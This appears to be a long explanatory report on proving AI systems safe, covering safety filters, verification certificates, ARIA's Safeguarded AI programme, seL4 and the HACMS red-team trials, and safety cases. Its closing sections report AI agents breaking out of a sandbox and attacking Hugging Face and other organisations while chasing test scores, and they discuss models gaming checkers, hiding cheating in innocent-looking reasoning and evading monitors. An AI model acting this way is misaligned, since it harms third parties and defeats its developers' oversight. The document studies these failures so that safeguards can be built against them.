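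The engineers could instead assume a larger disturbance from the start. If they assumed a disturbance of 1, the original fallback would still work, but the most heating the AI could use at *x* = 9 would drop from 1.4 to 0.9. At *x* = 10, the AI could not heat the tank at all. *CAGE* (2026), which applies gatekeeping to AI agents that use software tools, proves that any sound gate has to refuse some safe actions because it cannot distinguish them from nearby unsafe ones.

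Small errors in a model can also add up. If a model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, a proof covering *n* steps guarantees safety in the real world with probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. If *ε* is 0.1%, the guaranteed probability falls to 37% after 1,000 steps, which the tank's controller would reach in under 17 hours. The actual risk could be much lower, but the proof would not show it. One remedy is to require the verifier to approve the AI again after a limited time.

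Refusing an action can also interrupt a sensible plan. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) tested two ways of protecting drones from collisions when satellite positioning was unreliable. A filter that overrode risky actions brought no measurable gain in safety, because it looked only one step ahead and interrupted manoeuvres that took several. Giving the drones' controller a worst-case estimate of where everything was, without overriding its actions, cut near collisions by 90%. Looking one step ahead is enough for the tank, so this result doesn't contradict that proof, but it does show how much a filter's effectiveness depends on checking the right condition.

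### Barrier functions and Lyapunov functions

The tank is an easy case because its controller can keep it within the limits from anywhere inside them. A car 50 metres from a wall has not hit anything, but if it is travelling at 30 metres a second and its brakes slow it by 6 metres a second each second, it needs 75 metres to stop. A crash is already unavoidable. The gatekeeper has to keep the car out of such states as well, and it can do so with the function

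*h* = *d* − *v*²/12,

where *d* is the distance to the wall in metres and *v* is the speed in metres a second. At 30 metres a second *h* is −25. At 20 it is about 17, so the car can still stop.

A barrier function is negative in every unsafe state and zero or above at the start. Whenever it is zero or above, some action keeps it there, so a system that always takes such an action can never become unsafe. For the tank, *h* = 10 − |*x*| works.

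A Lyapunov function instead proves that a system returns to normal after a shock. It measures how far the system is from its target and falls at every step until the system reaches it. With the original fallback and no disturbance, *x*² falls by 19% a minute. With disturbances of up to 0.5, |*x*| still shrinks whenever it is above 5, so *x* always moves back towards the range from −5 to 5.

Some systems are too random for a proof that failure is impossible, but a proof can still limit the chance of failure. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) use a function whose value may sometimes rise but falls on average until the system reaches its goal. If the function is never negative, starts at 1 and is at least 100 in every unsafe state, the chance of reaching an unsafe state before the goal is at most 1%. Their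 method worked on three control tasks.

### Why checking is easier than finding

Barrier functions and Lyapunov functions are examples of certificates, which are mathematical objects that show a system meets a requirement and are much easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 is a solution. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro point out in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that a program of a few hundred lines can check a mathematical proof. People could then let an AI they do not trust search for the proof, as long as they trust the checker and the world model and understand the specification.

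Because AI can search for certificates, researchers now train neural networks to serve as certificates themselves. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020) describes the usual cycle. A learner adjusts a small network until it meets the conditions for a Lyapunov function at a sample of points. A solver then searches the whole range of states for a point where the conditions fail. If it finds one, the learner adds that point to the sample and trains the network again. In the paper's illustration, the third version of the network passes. Language models can also propose certificates, and *LLM2Cert* (2026) pairs these models with automatic checkers.

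Learned certificates are harder to check than a written proof, because the solver has to rule out a failure in every possible state. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) used tiny networks to certify hardware designs, and this checking took most of the computing time, though the method still scaled better than the traditional alternative. The work also grows quickly with the number of quantities that describe a system. A solver that divided the range of each quantity into ten would have to check 1,000 combinations for three quantities and 100 million for eight. Practical solvers avoid many of these checks, but their work still grows quickly as the number of quantities rises.

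The solver also has to be trustworthy. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) combines proofs about neural networks with proofs about the machines they control, but the program that checks the overall proof has to accept the neural network solver's answer without verifying it.

### What engineers have verified so far

The systems in this research are mostly small. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports verifying learned certificates for a third-order system, meaning one described by three numbers, in about two seconds on a desktop computer. An older solver ran for over an hour without an answer in three of four attempts. A power grid, however, takes thousands of numbers to describe, rather than three. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems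 with Formal Guarantees* (2023) splits bigger tasks into parts and certifies each part separately. The permitted chances of failure add up, so if each of five parts has a 1% chance of failing, the guarantee for the whole task is only 95%.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the most impressive physical demonstration, a safety filter for a modified F-16 fighter jet that the team tested with the US Air Force Test Pilot School in September 2024. The filter continually simulates a fallback manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and calculates how close the aircraft would come to breaking a limit during it. If *h* is that margin, the fallback's share of control is e^(−*βh*), where *β* sets how gradually it takes over. The share is about 5% when *βh* is 3 and reaches 100% when *h* is 0. The pilot therefore keeps nearly full control until the simulated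 turn would bring the aircraft close to a limit.

Human pilots deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and acceleration, and the filter passed all 14 tests. However, the measured acceleration briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a *g*. The world model had predicted no overshoot, but it treated the aircraft as a single point and ignored wind. The overshoot was harmless, but it showed that the proof did not quite hold in flight. Fourteen tests are also few, and none involved an AI pilot, although the filter would treat an AI pilot's commands in the same way as a person's.

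### Why large neural networks remain out of reach

The filter on the F-16 needs a model of the aircraft but no knowledge of what the pilot is thinking. Proving that a large neural network is safe by analysing its internal workings would be far harder.

Researchers can prove some properties of smaller networks. In a typical problem, a verification tool receives an image classifier, one image and a limit on how much each pixel may change, and has to prove that no permitted change alters the classifier's answer. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared 13 tools on this and other kinds of problem. A tool lost 15 times as many points for a wrong answer as it earned for a right one. They call neural network verification an open problem despite years of progress.

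The simplest method works out a range for each value inside the network and passes these ranges forward to get a range for the output. The ranges can become much too wide. Suppose a number *y* is between 0 and 2, and the network later subtracts *y* from itself. The answer is always 0, but a tool that tracks only the range of *y* gives a range of −2 to 2. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, avoids this by using linear bounds, which keep track of how values depend on each other. Its bounds can still be too loose to show whether the output stays within limits, so it also splits the problem into cases. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Each ReLU gives two cases, so 300 of them could in principle give 2^300 cases, or about 10^90.

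Tools rule out most of these cases early, but no known method is fast on every network. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) notes that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Most computer scientists believe no method is always fast on NP-complete problems. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with a single layer, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) reports the same for networks only four units wide. These results concern the worst case, and developers can sometimes design a network to be easier to verify, but nobody designs frontier models that way.

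A proof also may not describe the network as it runs on a real computer. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and the result can depend on the order in which a chip adds the numbers. Ladner and colleagues had to specify the exact software version used to check disputed answers, and they still could not settle every borderline case in a way that would hold on other systems.

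Language models accept a far larger range of inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10^94 possible prompts of 20 fragments. *BEAVER* (2025) says that researchers generally consider a full proof infeasible for models of this size, and offers a limited alternative. Its method explores the most probable replies to a prompt and adds up their probabilities. If the acceptable replies found so far account for 92% and the harmful ones for 3%, the chance of a harmful reply is between 3% and 8%. More computing narrows the range, but only for that prompt.

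Understanding how a network works might make shorter proofs possible. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested this on one-layer networks, similar to language models, whose only task was to pick the largest of several numbers. Better understanding did shorten the proofs, but small unexplained errors built up as the proof progressed, even on this toy task.

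Even with unlimited computing power, somebody would have to specify what to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the requirement that an AI never give advice it believes to be harmful. To verify that, people would need a reliable way to read the AI's beliefs, which they do not have. This is a large part of the case for a gatekeeper, which checks the proposed action and does not require anyone to explain how the network works. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a model of the world may be much simpler than the AI acting in it, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well.

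### The difficulty of specifying harm

A gatekeeper for a general-purpose assistant would need a definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues offer one as a starting point. Outcomes have values from 0 to 1, and each situation has a default value, representing what people would normally expect. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and some other action would have led to a better one. If a patient's default is 0.7 and a doctor chooses a treatment that leads to 0.5 when another would have led to 0.8, the doctor has caused harm. If the default were 0.4, the same treatment would count as harmless, so what counts as harm depends heavily on who sets the default.

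An imprecise specification is especially risky with a capable AI, because the AI may find actions that satisfy the specification's wording but defeat its purpose. The rapid cooling of the tank is a simple example. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) distinguishes proving that a document meets a stated test, such as how many of its claims have support, from proving that a legal brief is sound or a diagnosis is correct, and attempts only the first.

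Dalrymple and colleagues answer that many useful specifications don't mention harm. Engineers could prove that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials, or that an AI chip works only in a permitted place. For a self-driving car, they can specify that the whole vehicle avoids collisions without defining what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly. AI could also suggest specifications and find cases where two versions differ. Dalrymple and colleagues add that most other approaches to safety also need some formal statement of what the AI should aim for.

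That last reply seems weaker than the others. When developers train a model towards a flawed goal, testers at least know that they still have to look for problems, whereas people may stop looking once they have a proof, even if its specification is flawed. ARIA accepts that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, and it wants better tools for people to examine them.

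### The difficulty of modelling people and living things

For ordinary software, a verifier can start from a known description of the computer, but *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) observed that AI systems, and robots in particular, act in surroundings that their designers know only partly. The essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which to derive strong guarantees, and that even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough. Biology is probably the hardest case, and the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares one proposed biological specification to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

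Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. It can list everything a person might do, without predicting which they will choose, and the AI's actions must then be safe in every case. This avoids false confidence, but it can make an AI very cautious. If a pedestrian might step out 5 metres ahead at any moment, the barrier function for a car would limit it to about 28 kilometres an hour, even before allowing for reaction time. For an AI that advises millions of people, the list of possible reactions might be so long that the gatekeeper would refuse almost everything.

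They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate enough world models are possible. But a guarantee has to cover every action the AI might take, while an attacker needs only one plan that works. An AI could know enough biology to make one dangerous pathogen while nobody, including the AI, knew enough to prove that any given molecule was harmless. The AI's knowledge might also be in a form that people could not audit.

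Their most persuasive reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least requires writing them down. A regulator can challenge the claim that *w* never exceeds 0.5, whereas the assumption that future users will behave like the testers often goes unstated. This is a good reason to write models for tanks, aircraft and power grids, where engineers can measure the disturbances. The argument is weaker for social questions, where people may not agree on what to measure.

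Attackers can also exploit whatever a model leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by interfering with physical hardware. They suggest extending the proofs to the chips and sensors, and designing this hardware to reveal tampering. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects more general doubts, including that a proof about an algorithm can never fully establish how a physical machine running it will behave. This rules out certainty, but engineers could still make failures much rarer, as they did with bridges.

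A gatekeeper also protects people only from the AI systems it checks. *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that building provably safe tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive, because a rival could offer a system that refuses fewer requests. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a technical solution is not enough unless people adopt it globally, and ARIA now thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The operator of a power grid can still install a gatekeeper without waiting for others to agree.

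## Verified software and ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

A gatekeeper is a computer program, so an attacker who finds a flaw in its code might be able to switch it off. The operator of a power grid would therefore want a proof about the gatekeeper's software as well as one about the grid. The proof about the software is usually easier, because engineers know how the computer works.

### How a proof about a program works

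Suppose a bank uses a small program to handle withdrawals. If a customer has a balance *b* and asks for an amount *a*, the new balance is

*b* − *a* if *a* ≤ *b*, and *b* otherwise.

The specification requires that a balance of zero or more never becomes negative. The proof has two cases. If *a* ≤ *b*, the new balance is *b* − *a*, which is at least zero. Otherwise the balance stays at *b*, which was already at least zero. These cases cover every possible balance and amount.

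A proof checker confirms that each step of such a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, whether a person or a machine wrote the proof.

But the withdrawal program has a serious fault, because a customer who asks to withdraw −50 ends up 50 richer. The proof is still valid, because the specification doesn't forbid a balance from rising. If the engineers add the requirement that a withdrawal never increases the balance, they will be unable to prove that the program meets it, because the program violates it. They can see from where the proof fails that the problem is negative amounts.

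A tester who tried a thousand positive amounts would have found nothing wrong. Tests are also easier to cheat, because an AI agent that knows them can write a program that recognises those inputs and returns the expected answers. This fails against a proof checker, because the proof has to cover inputs that nobody has listed. ARIA plans to publish its tools so that AI companies can train models with them. It expects undeserved rewards to be much harder for models to earn from a checker than from tests.

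An agent could still cheat by weakening the specification, adding a false assumption from which it could prove anything, or exploiting a mistake in the checker. People can catch the first two by reading the specification and the list of assumptions, and can make the third unlikely by keeping the checker small enough to examine closely.

### The seL4 kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited control of the hardware, so one mistake in it can undermine every program on the computer. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning its designers kept it as small as they could. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe what they believe was the first proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel does what its specification requires.

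"seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel" describes the seL4 kernel at three levels. The top level states what each operation does, the middle level adds the details of the design, and the bottom level is 8,700 lines of C code. The paper proves that the design does only what the top level allows, and that the code does only what the design allows. The kernel therefore never crashes or enters an endless loop, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

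Most of the effort in the first of these two proofs went into invariants, which are statements that remain true whatever the kernel does. One example is that no two objects in its memory overlap. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants and had to show that every operation preserves them.

The proof ran to 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, nine of which went into general tools and methods. Designing and writing the kernel had taken just over two person-years. People using an early version had found 16 defects, and the verification uncovered another 144. Many were simple typing errors, but some could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. The verified kernel was also nearly as fast as its rivals. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that it was about 10% slower than an unverified competitor on the operation that matters most for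 a microkernel's speed.

Changing verified code can take a lot of work. When Klein and colleagues added a simple, self-contained feature, updating the proof took less than a week. Another change affected under 5% of the code but broke many invariants, and the new proof took about a person-year. Few companies that update their software every week could put that much work into one change.

### Trying to break into verified vehicles

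A correct proof doesn't guarantee that attackers will fail, because they may find a route that the specification ignores. The US military's research agency, DARPA, tested this in High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme it launched in 2012. Its engineers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a small drone and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry pilots. Professional hackers, known as a red team, then tried to break in remotely. They had six weeks each time, with full access to the source code and design documents.

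| Stage | Software on the small drone | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Ordinary software | The red team took control in flight |
| End of phase 1 | About 80,000 lines of high-assurance code | The red team found no way in |
| End of phase 2 | seL4 separating critical code from ordinary Linux software | The red team could not break in, or disrupt the flight even after being handed control of the Linux part |

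In one phase 2 test, the red team attacked from inside the Linux part and destroyed the camera software there, but the drone kept flying normally. The helicopter passed the same security tests, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling. Fisher and colleagues report that in phase 3, neither a disloyal maintenance worker nor a camera with malicious software already installed could make the helicopter leave its permitted area. Hackers at the DEF CON security conference later failed to take over the drone, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*.

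The proofs account for only part of the difference between the first two rows. The original drone had no security at all, and the engineers added a check on who was sending commands as well as proofs about its code. An unverified version of that check might have stopped the first attack. Phase 2 is better evidence, because the attackers already controlled software on the same computer and seL4 kept them away from the flight controls.

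The trials also excluded attacks on the hardware and attacks that required physical access to the vehicle. A human red team with six weeks is a weaker opponent than thousands of AI agents would be. More skilled attackers can't defeat a valid proof whose assumptions hold, but they may be better at finding an assumption that fails.

### How progress overtook ARIA's programme

ARIA wanted to extend this kind of assurance from ordinary software to AI. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme started in mid-2024 and aimed to build a gatekeeper that would give AI numerical safety guarantees like those ARIA said people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. The first strand would create the mathematical tools. In the second, ARIA would give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop AI that could use them. The third would show AI working behind gatekeepers in areas such as energy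 networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

By April 2025 the third strand had nine research teams, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of their work. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade people around the world to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

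In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand. Dalrymple had come to think he would probably fund none of the applicants, because he expected general-purpose models to gain the necessary abilities soon without ARIA's help. He mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, who replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools.

ARIA next changed the third strand, dropping its plan for a second round of projects in areas such as energy but letting existing teams finish their work. It had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to offer AI than a general-purpose chat service, in the hope that companies might not make the riskiest models openly available. ARIA concluded from the pace of progress that this hope had been mistaken.

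Ammann's plan, published in May 2026, completed the change. ARIA no longer expected governments to agree on gatekeepers in time, so it would try to make society more resilient to whatever AI others released, starting with cybersecurity. The programme ends in late 2027, so ARIA replaced its main route to impact roughly halfway through.

Rapid AI progress undercut two strands of the programme. The machine-learning strand became unnecessary because commercial AI was about to do the same job, which saved public money and may have made the tools available sooner. The gatekeeper strand lost much of its purpose because companies were releasing powerful models before ARIA could demonstrate an alternative. Only the second case shows safety work falling behind, and faster research alone might not have solved that problem, because rival companies and governments would still have had to agree to use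 the result.

### What the programme funds now

The tools are for groups of AI agents that work on very large proofs. Under ARIA's plan, each agent would explore in its own copy of the project, and the shared database would accept a claim only if its proof passed the checker. ARIA also supports more than 20 theory projects, many of which aim to develop a common mathematical language for describing software, machines and uncertain events.

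In its cybersecurity call of 20 May 2026, ARIA offered £20 million for teams to build important software components and prove their main security properties. Each team works in eight-week cycles. It spends six weeks building the software and proving its properties, an independent red team attacks the result for a week, and the last week is for choosing the next target. This lets ARIA set harder goals as AI improves, instead of fixing them years ahead as it did in 2024.

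ARIA has since chosen eight projects, worth £22 million in total. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. A further call has been open since September, with decisions due on 30 November, though Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notes that ARIA may fund nobody in a given round. The May timetable lets projects run until the end of November 2027, so most of the red-team results are still to come.

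### How well AI can write proofs

Proofs need to get faster because AI now writes code so quickly. ARIA's plan cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line biology program by itself, a job that would take people an estimated two to 17 weeks. The seL4 proof took 11 person-years for 8,700 lines once the general tools existed. At that rate, proving a 16,000-line program correct would take about 20 person-years. Most programs don't need so complete a proof, but the comparison gives an idea of how much AI would have to speed up the work.

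For evidence that AI can help, ARIA relied in May on a 2025 benchmark by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues. It contains 12,504 specifications in three languages for writing verified programs. Given only the specification, existing language models produced code with a valid proof for some tasks and failed on the rest:

| Language | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 18% |
| Verus | 44% | 56% |
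| Lean | 27% | 73% |

A high failure rate matters less here than in most uses of AI. The checker rejects bad proofs, so a failed attempt wastes computing time but doesn't put faulty code into service. If a model had a 27% chance of success on each independent attempt, it would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. In practice the attempts are not independent, because a model that lacks the key idea for a proof will probably miss it every time.

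These figures are more than a year old, so current models would probably do better. But the benchmark supplies the specification, which is often the hardest part to get right. Success on thousands of separate tasks is also weak evidence of how models would do on a system like seL4, where a change in one place can break proofs in many others. ARIA treats it as a hypothesis that AI can make proofs practical for production software. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a June 2026 post on behalf of the programme, likewise asks whether these methods can move from securing software in principle to securing critical industrial software fast enough to matter.

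ARIA hopes for a lot from each eight-week cycle. In six weeks, a team of four can do a little under half a person-year of work. Klein and colleagues estimated that another proof like seL4's would take six person-years with their methods. To finish one in a single cycle, AI would have to make the team about 13 times as productive. Teams don't have to attempt anything that large, and they can spend an average of £200,000 per cycle on computing.

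### Stating what the software should do

If AI makes proofs easy to produce, people will have to put more of their effort into deciding what to prove. Klein and colleagues point out that the specification of seL4 is only a third as long as the code and much easier to reason about. That helps, but a reviewer still has to read thousands of lines.

Some software is much easier to specify. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, is correct if the translated program behaves like the original. Fisher and colleagues point out that nobody can define a correct kernel so briefly, and they think this partly explains why the seL4 kernel took so much more work than CompCert, a verified compiler.

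HACMS shows how a sensible requirement can be incomplete. Its engineers proved that the drone discards every command from someone without the right credentials. A drone that ignored all commands would also meet that requirement, so they also proved that the motors eventually act on every valid command that reaches the drone. A hospital's records system would need far more requirements, and much of what they should cover might be known only to nurses and clerks.

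ARIA is therefore funding tools that help people put unstated knowledge into words and that look for unusual cases in which a specification gives the wrong answer. If the same AI drafts the specification and writes the code, it may misunderstand the request in the same way both times, and the proof will succeed even though the code doesn't do what was asked. Comparing its specification with one drafted by a second AI would catch only the mistakes that the two don't share.

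Even a perfect specification may involve a choice that engineers have no authority to make, such as how much risk of a blackout is acceptable. ARIA has a separate strand on how the people affected could settle such questions. That strand also covers how a regulator who receives a proof could confirm that it applies to the software actually running.

### What proofs cannot protect

Verified software can still have faults in the parts that its proof assumes to be correct. In 2011, researchers who tested compilers with random programs reported 325 bugs, a few of them in CompCert. Fisher and colleagues say that the CompCert bugs were all in parts that its proof had assumed to be correct. The 2011 researchers found no wrong translations in the verified part after about six years of computer time.

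For seL4, those assumptions originally covered the hardware, the compiler, 600 lines of low-level code and the 1,200 lines that start the kernel. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, therefore counts 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C as verified. The group later proved that the compiled program matches the C code, which removed the need to trust the compiler. The assumptions about hardware are harder to remove, because manufacturers usually describe their chips in hundreds of pages of ordinary prose, which two companies can read differently. An attacker may also learn a secret from how long a chip takes to do a calculation or how much power it draws, which a proof about the code doesn't normally cover.

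Most software in use today has not been proved correct and may never be. Fisher and colleagues advise against trying to verify existing code, since engineers who write a program and its proof together can choose designs that are easy to prove. They recommend isolating old software in a compartment enforced by a verified kernel, as they did with the Linux part of the drone. The old software can still fail, but it can't make the rest of the system fail. Weaker checks can also cover far more code. A tool at Facebook analysed each change to millions of lines of code in under ten minutes, though it ruled out only a few kinds of mistake.

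Attackers can also deceive people instead of breaking into software. ARIA estimates that 30–40% of cyberattack costs come from attacks that involve no phishing, other deception or tampering with suppliers. Verified software could prevent at most that share, and probably less, because some criminals who could no longer exploit the code would try to trick staff instead. The share it could prevent might grow if AI makes software flaws much cheaper to exploit.

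### How much of the exposure window could close

Verified software doesn't help a company install fixes sooner or make attackers slower. It reduces the number of fixes that the company needs, and so the number of exposure windows. In the earlier example, a company had 12 urgent fixes a year, each of which left it open to attack for 13.75 days, and AI then tripled the number of flaws. Suppose the company replaces some of its software with verified components that never need an urgent fix:

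| Share of urgent fixes that verification removes | Urgent fixes a year | Time with at least one window open |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 74% |
| Half | 18 | 49% |
| Two-thirds | 12 | 36% |
| Nine-tenths | 3.6 | 13% |

Verification would have to remove two-thirds of the urgent fixes just to return the company to where it was before AI tripled them. Few companies could replace that much software quickly. They might gain more from a few verified components that protect everything else. In 2025, Dalrymple's favourite candidate was a verified firewall for the links between parts of a power grid or water system. These links once had their own wires but now often run over the internet. An operator could put the firewall in front of old equipment without rewriting its software. The firewall would not protect the equipment if an engineer plugged in an infected laptop behind it.

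None of this is likely to arrive before AI attackers improve further. ARIA's teams have until late 2027 to build their components, and operators will then need to test and install them. Earlier work spread slowly even when it succeeded. HACMS ended with strong results, and Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* reports that in 2023 DARPA named HACMS its most influential programme from a decade earlier. Yet 13 years after HACMS began, the US Air Force was still only preparing to try such software on its Reaper drones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software*.

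Part of that delay came from the cost of proofs and the shortage of people who could write them, and AI may reduce both. AI would do less to persuade buyers who see no reason to pay for verified software. Fisher and colleagues suggest that verification might become a very good investment in some industries if software companies had to pay for the damage their faulty code causes.

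## Conditions for training, using and releasing more capable models

Verified software will take years to spread, and AI companies will train many new models in the meantime. They can keep safeguards from falling behind by holding each model back until its safeguards are ready. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this at times in 2026, and on 30 November each published a proposal to make it a general rule. Such a rule works only if somebody can tell when a model has become too capable for its safeguards, and if a company that breaks the rule ends up worse off.

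### Tying safeguards to capability

A capability threshold is a level of ability beyond which a developer requires stronger safeguards. The developer describes a dangerous ability, chooses a test for it and decides on the safeguard before any model reaches that level. These are simplified examples:

| Threshold | Test | Safeguard required beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| The model could help a novice make a dangerous virus | Novices attempt laboratory tasks with and without the model | Filters on biological requests, and protection against theft of the model |
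| The model can break into a well-defended network unaided | Attempts on simulated networks | Only vetted organisations may use its full cyber abilities |
| The model can do most of the work of building its successor | Trials on the company's own research tasks | A waiting period before researchers may use it |

An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the policies of three leading companies. All three typically called for tests during training, before deployment and afterwards, because further training can add abilities and users can find ones that testers missed. A developer also has to stop before a model reaches the threshold where its safeguards become inadequate, because the model can improve between tests. If its score can grow by half between one test and the next, and the safeguards are good enough up to a score of 100, the developer has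 to stop and strengthen them at about 67.

The policies also set conditions for halting development if safeguards are too weak, but a company can rewrite its own policy. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would not pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. Even when a policy does not change, people can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, as METR and Anthropic did over Anthropic's July models.

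Many rules apply mainly to models that a company releases, although a model can do harm before then. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU law, covers models the company has released, but covers models in internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a broader practice, in which a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before public release.

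### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should also be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. When nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, ordinary testing allows it to go ahead unless testers find a problem, whereas a safety case requires the developer to argue convincingly that it is safe enough first.

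On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents, called safety cases, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In these runs, a grader scores the model's attempts at tasks. A short safety case for such a run might look like the example below. Its figures are invented, and the sandbox it mentions is a closed-off computing environment in which the model works.

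| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model will not cause serious harm outside the company's systems during this run |
| Argument | The sandbox keeps the model off the internet, and a monitor stops the run if the sandbox fails |
| Evidence | The model got out in 1 of 100 trials, and the monitor caught 95 of 100 planted violations |
| Assumption most likely to fail | The sandbox and the monitor fail independently of each other |

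If the assumption holds, the chance that both safeguards fail in a trial is 1% × 5%, or one in 2,000. But a model capable enough to escape the sandbox may also be capable enough to evade the monitor. In the worst case, the monitor misses every escape and the chance is one in 100, which is 20 times higher. Reviewers should therefore check how the monitor performed in the trial where the sandbox failed, although one such trial is too few to show how reliably the monitor catches escapes.

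The model also keeps learning during the run, so the evidence goes out of date. OpenAI therefore recommends repeatedly attacking its own sandboxes with versions of the model saved during training. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines also advise developers to avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its tasks, keep records of its actions that nobody can alter, and have a live monitor that can pause a run automatically. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, because training could then teach the model to write innocent-looking reasoning while it went on cheating, and the monitor would lose its best source of warning.

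OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unfamiliar complexity. An aircraft engineer can usually list the ways a part fails, but an AI developer may discover a new kind of failure only when a model does something unexpected. The September guidelines also do not cover the use of models after training.

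### What happened when containment failed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities when the agents broke into Hugging Face's real systems. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. METR's independent investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

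If METR is right, the agents attacked Hugging Face because they were pursuing a score and the company's systems seemed useful for that, which required no hostility towards the company. The incident is weak evidence about how often agents would attack anyone during office work, because these agents were doing a hacking test at the time, but it is much stronger evidence against relying on a sandbox.

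OpenAI was also slow to notice. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its August technical report. Afterwards it cut its training systems off from the live internet and added further layers of isolation. It now monitors all internal uses of its frontier models that involve tools.

These changes did not prevent another failure. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that on 20 September a model in training gained limited internet access that it should not have had. OpenAI has since built what it calls a Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. But the order can be given only once a problem has been detected. In July, OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to discover who was responsible, so faster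 detection would have helped far more than a faster way to stop the model.

Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. It disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during faulty evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency. At both companies, the models caused harm before release, while the developer was still training or testing them. A law that takes effect only on release would have applied too late to prevent these incidents.

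### Why a passed test may not predict behaviour

A test covers only some of what people will later ask a model to do. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in one type of task, which makes up one in 1,000 uses. If testers try 500 typical uses, there is a 61% chance that none of them includes this task. Once the model handles a million tasks a day, this type comes up about 1,000 times a day.

Passing also means less if the developer kept revising the model until it passed. Suppose a flawed model has a 10% chance of passing a test by luck. If a developer tries ten flawed versions, and their results are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes. Testers can reduce this problem by keeping some tests secret and using them only once.

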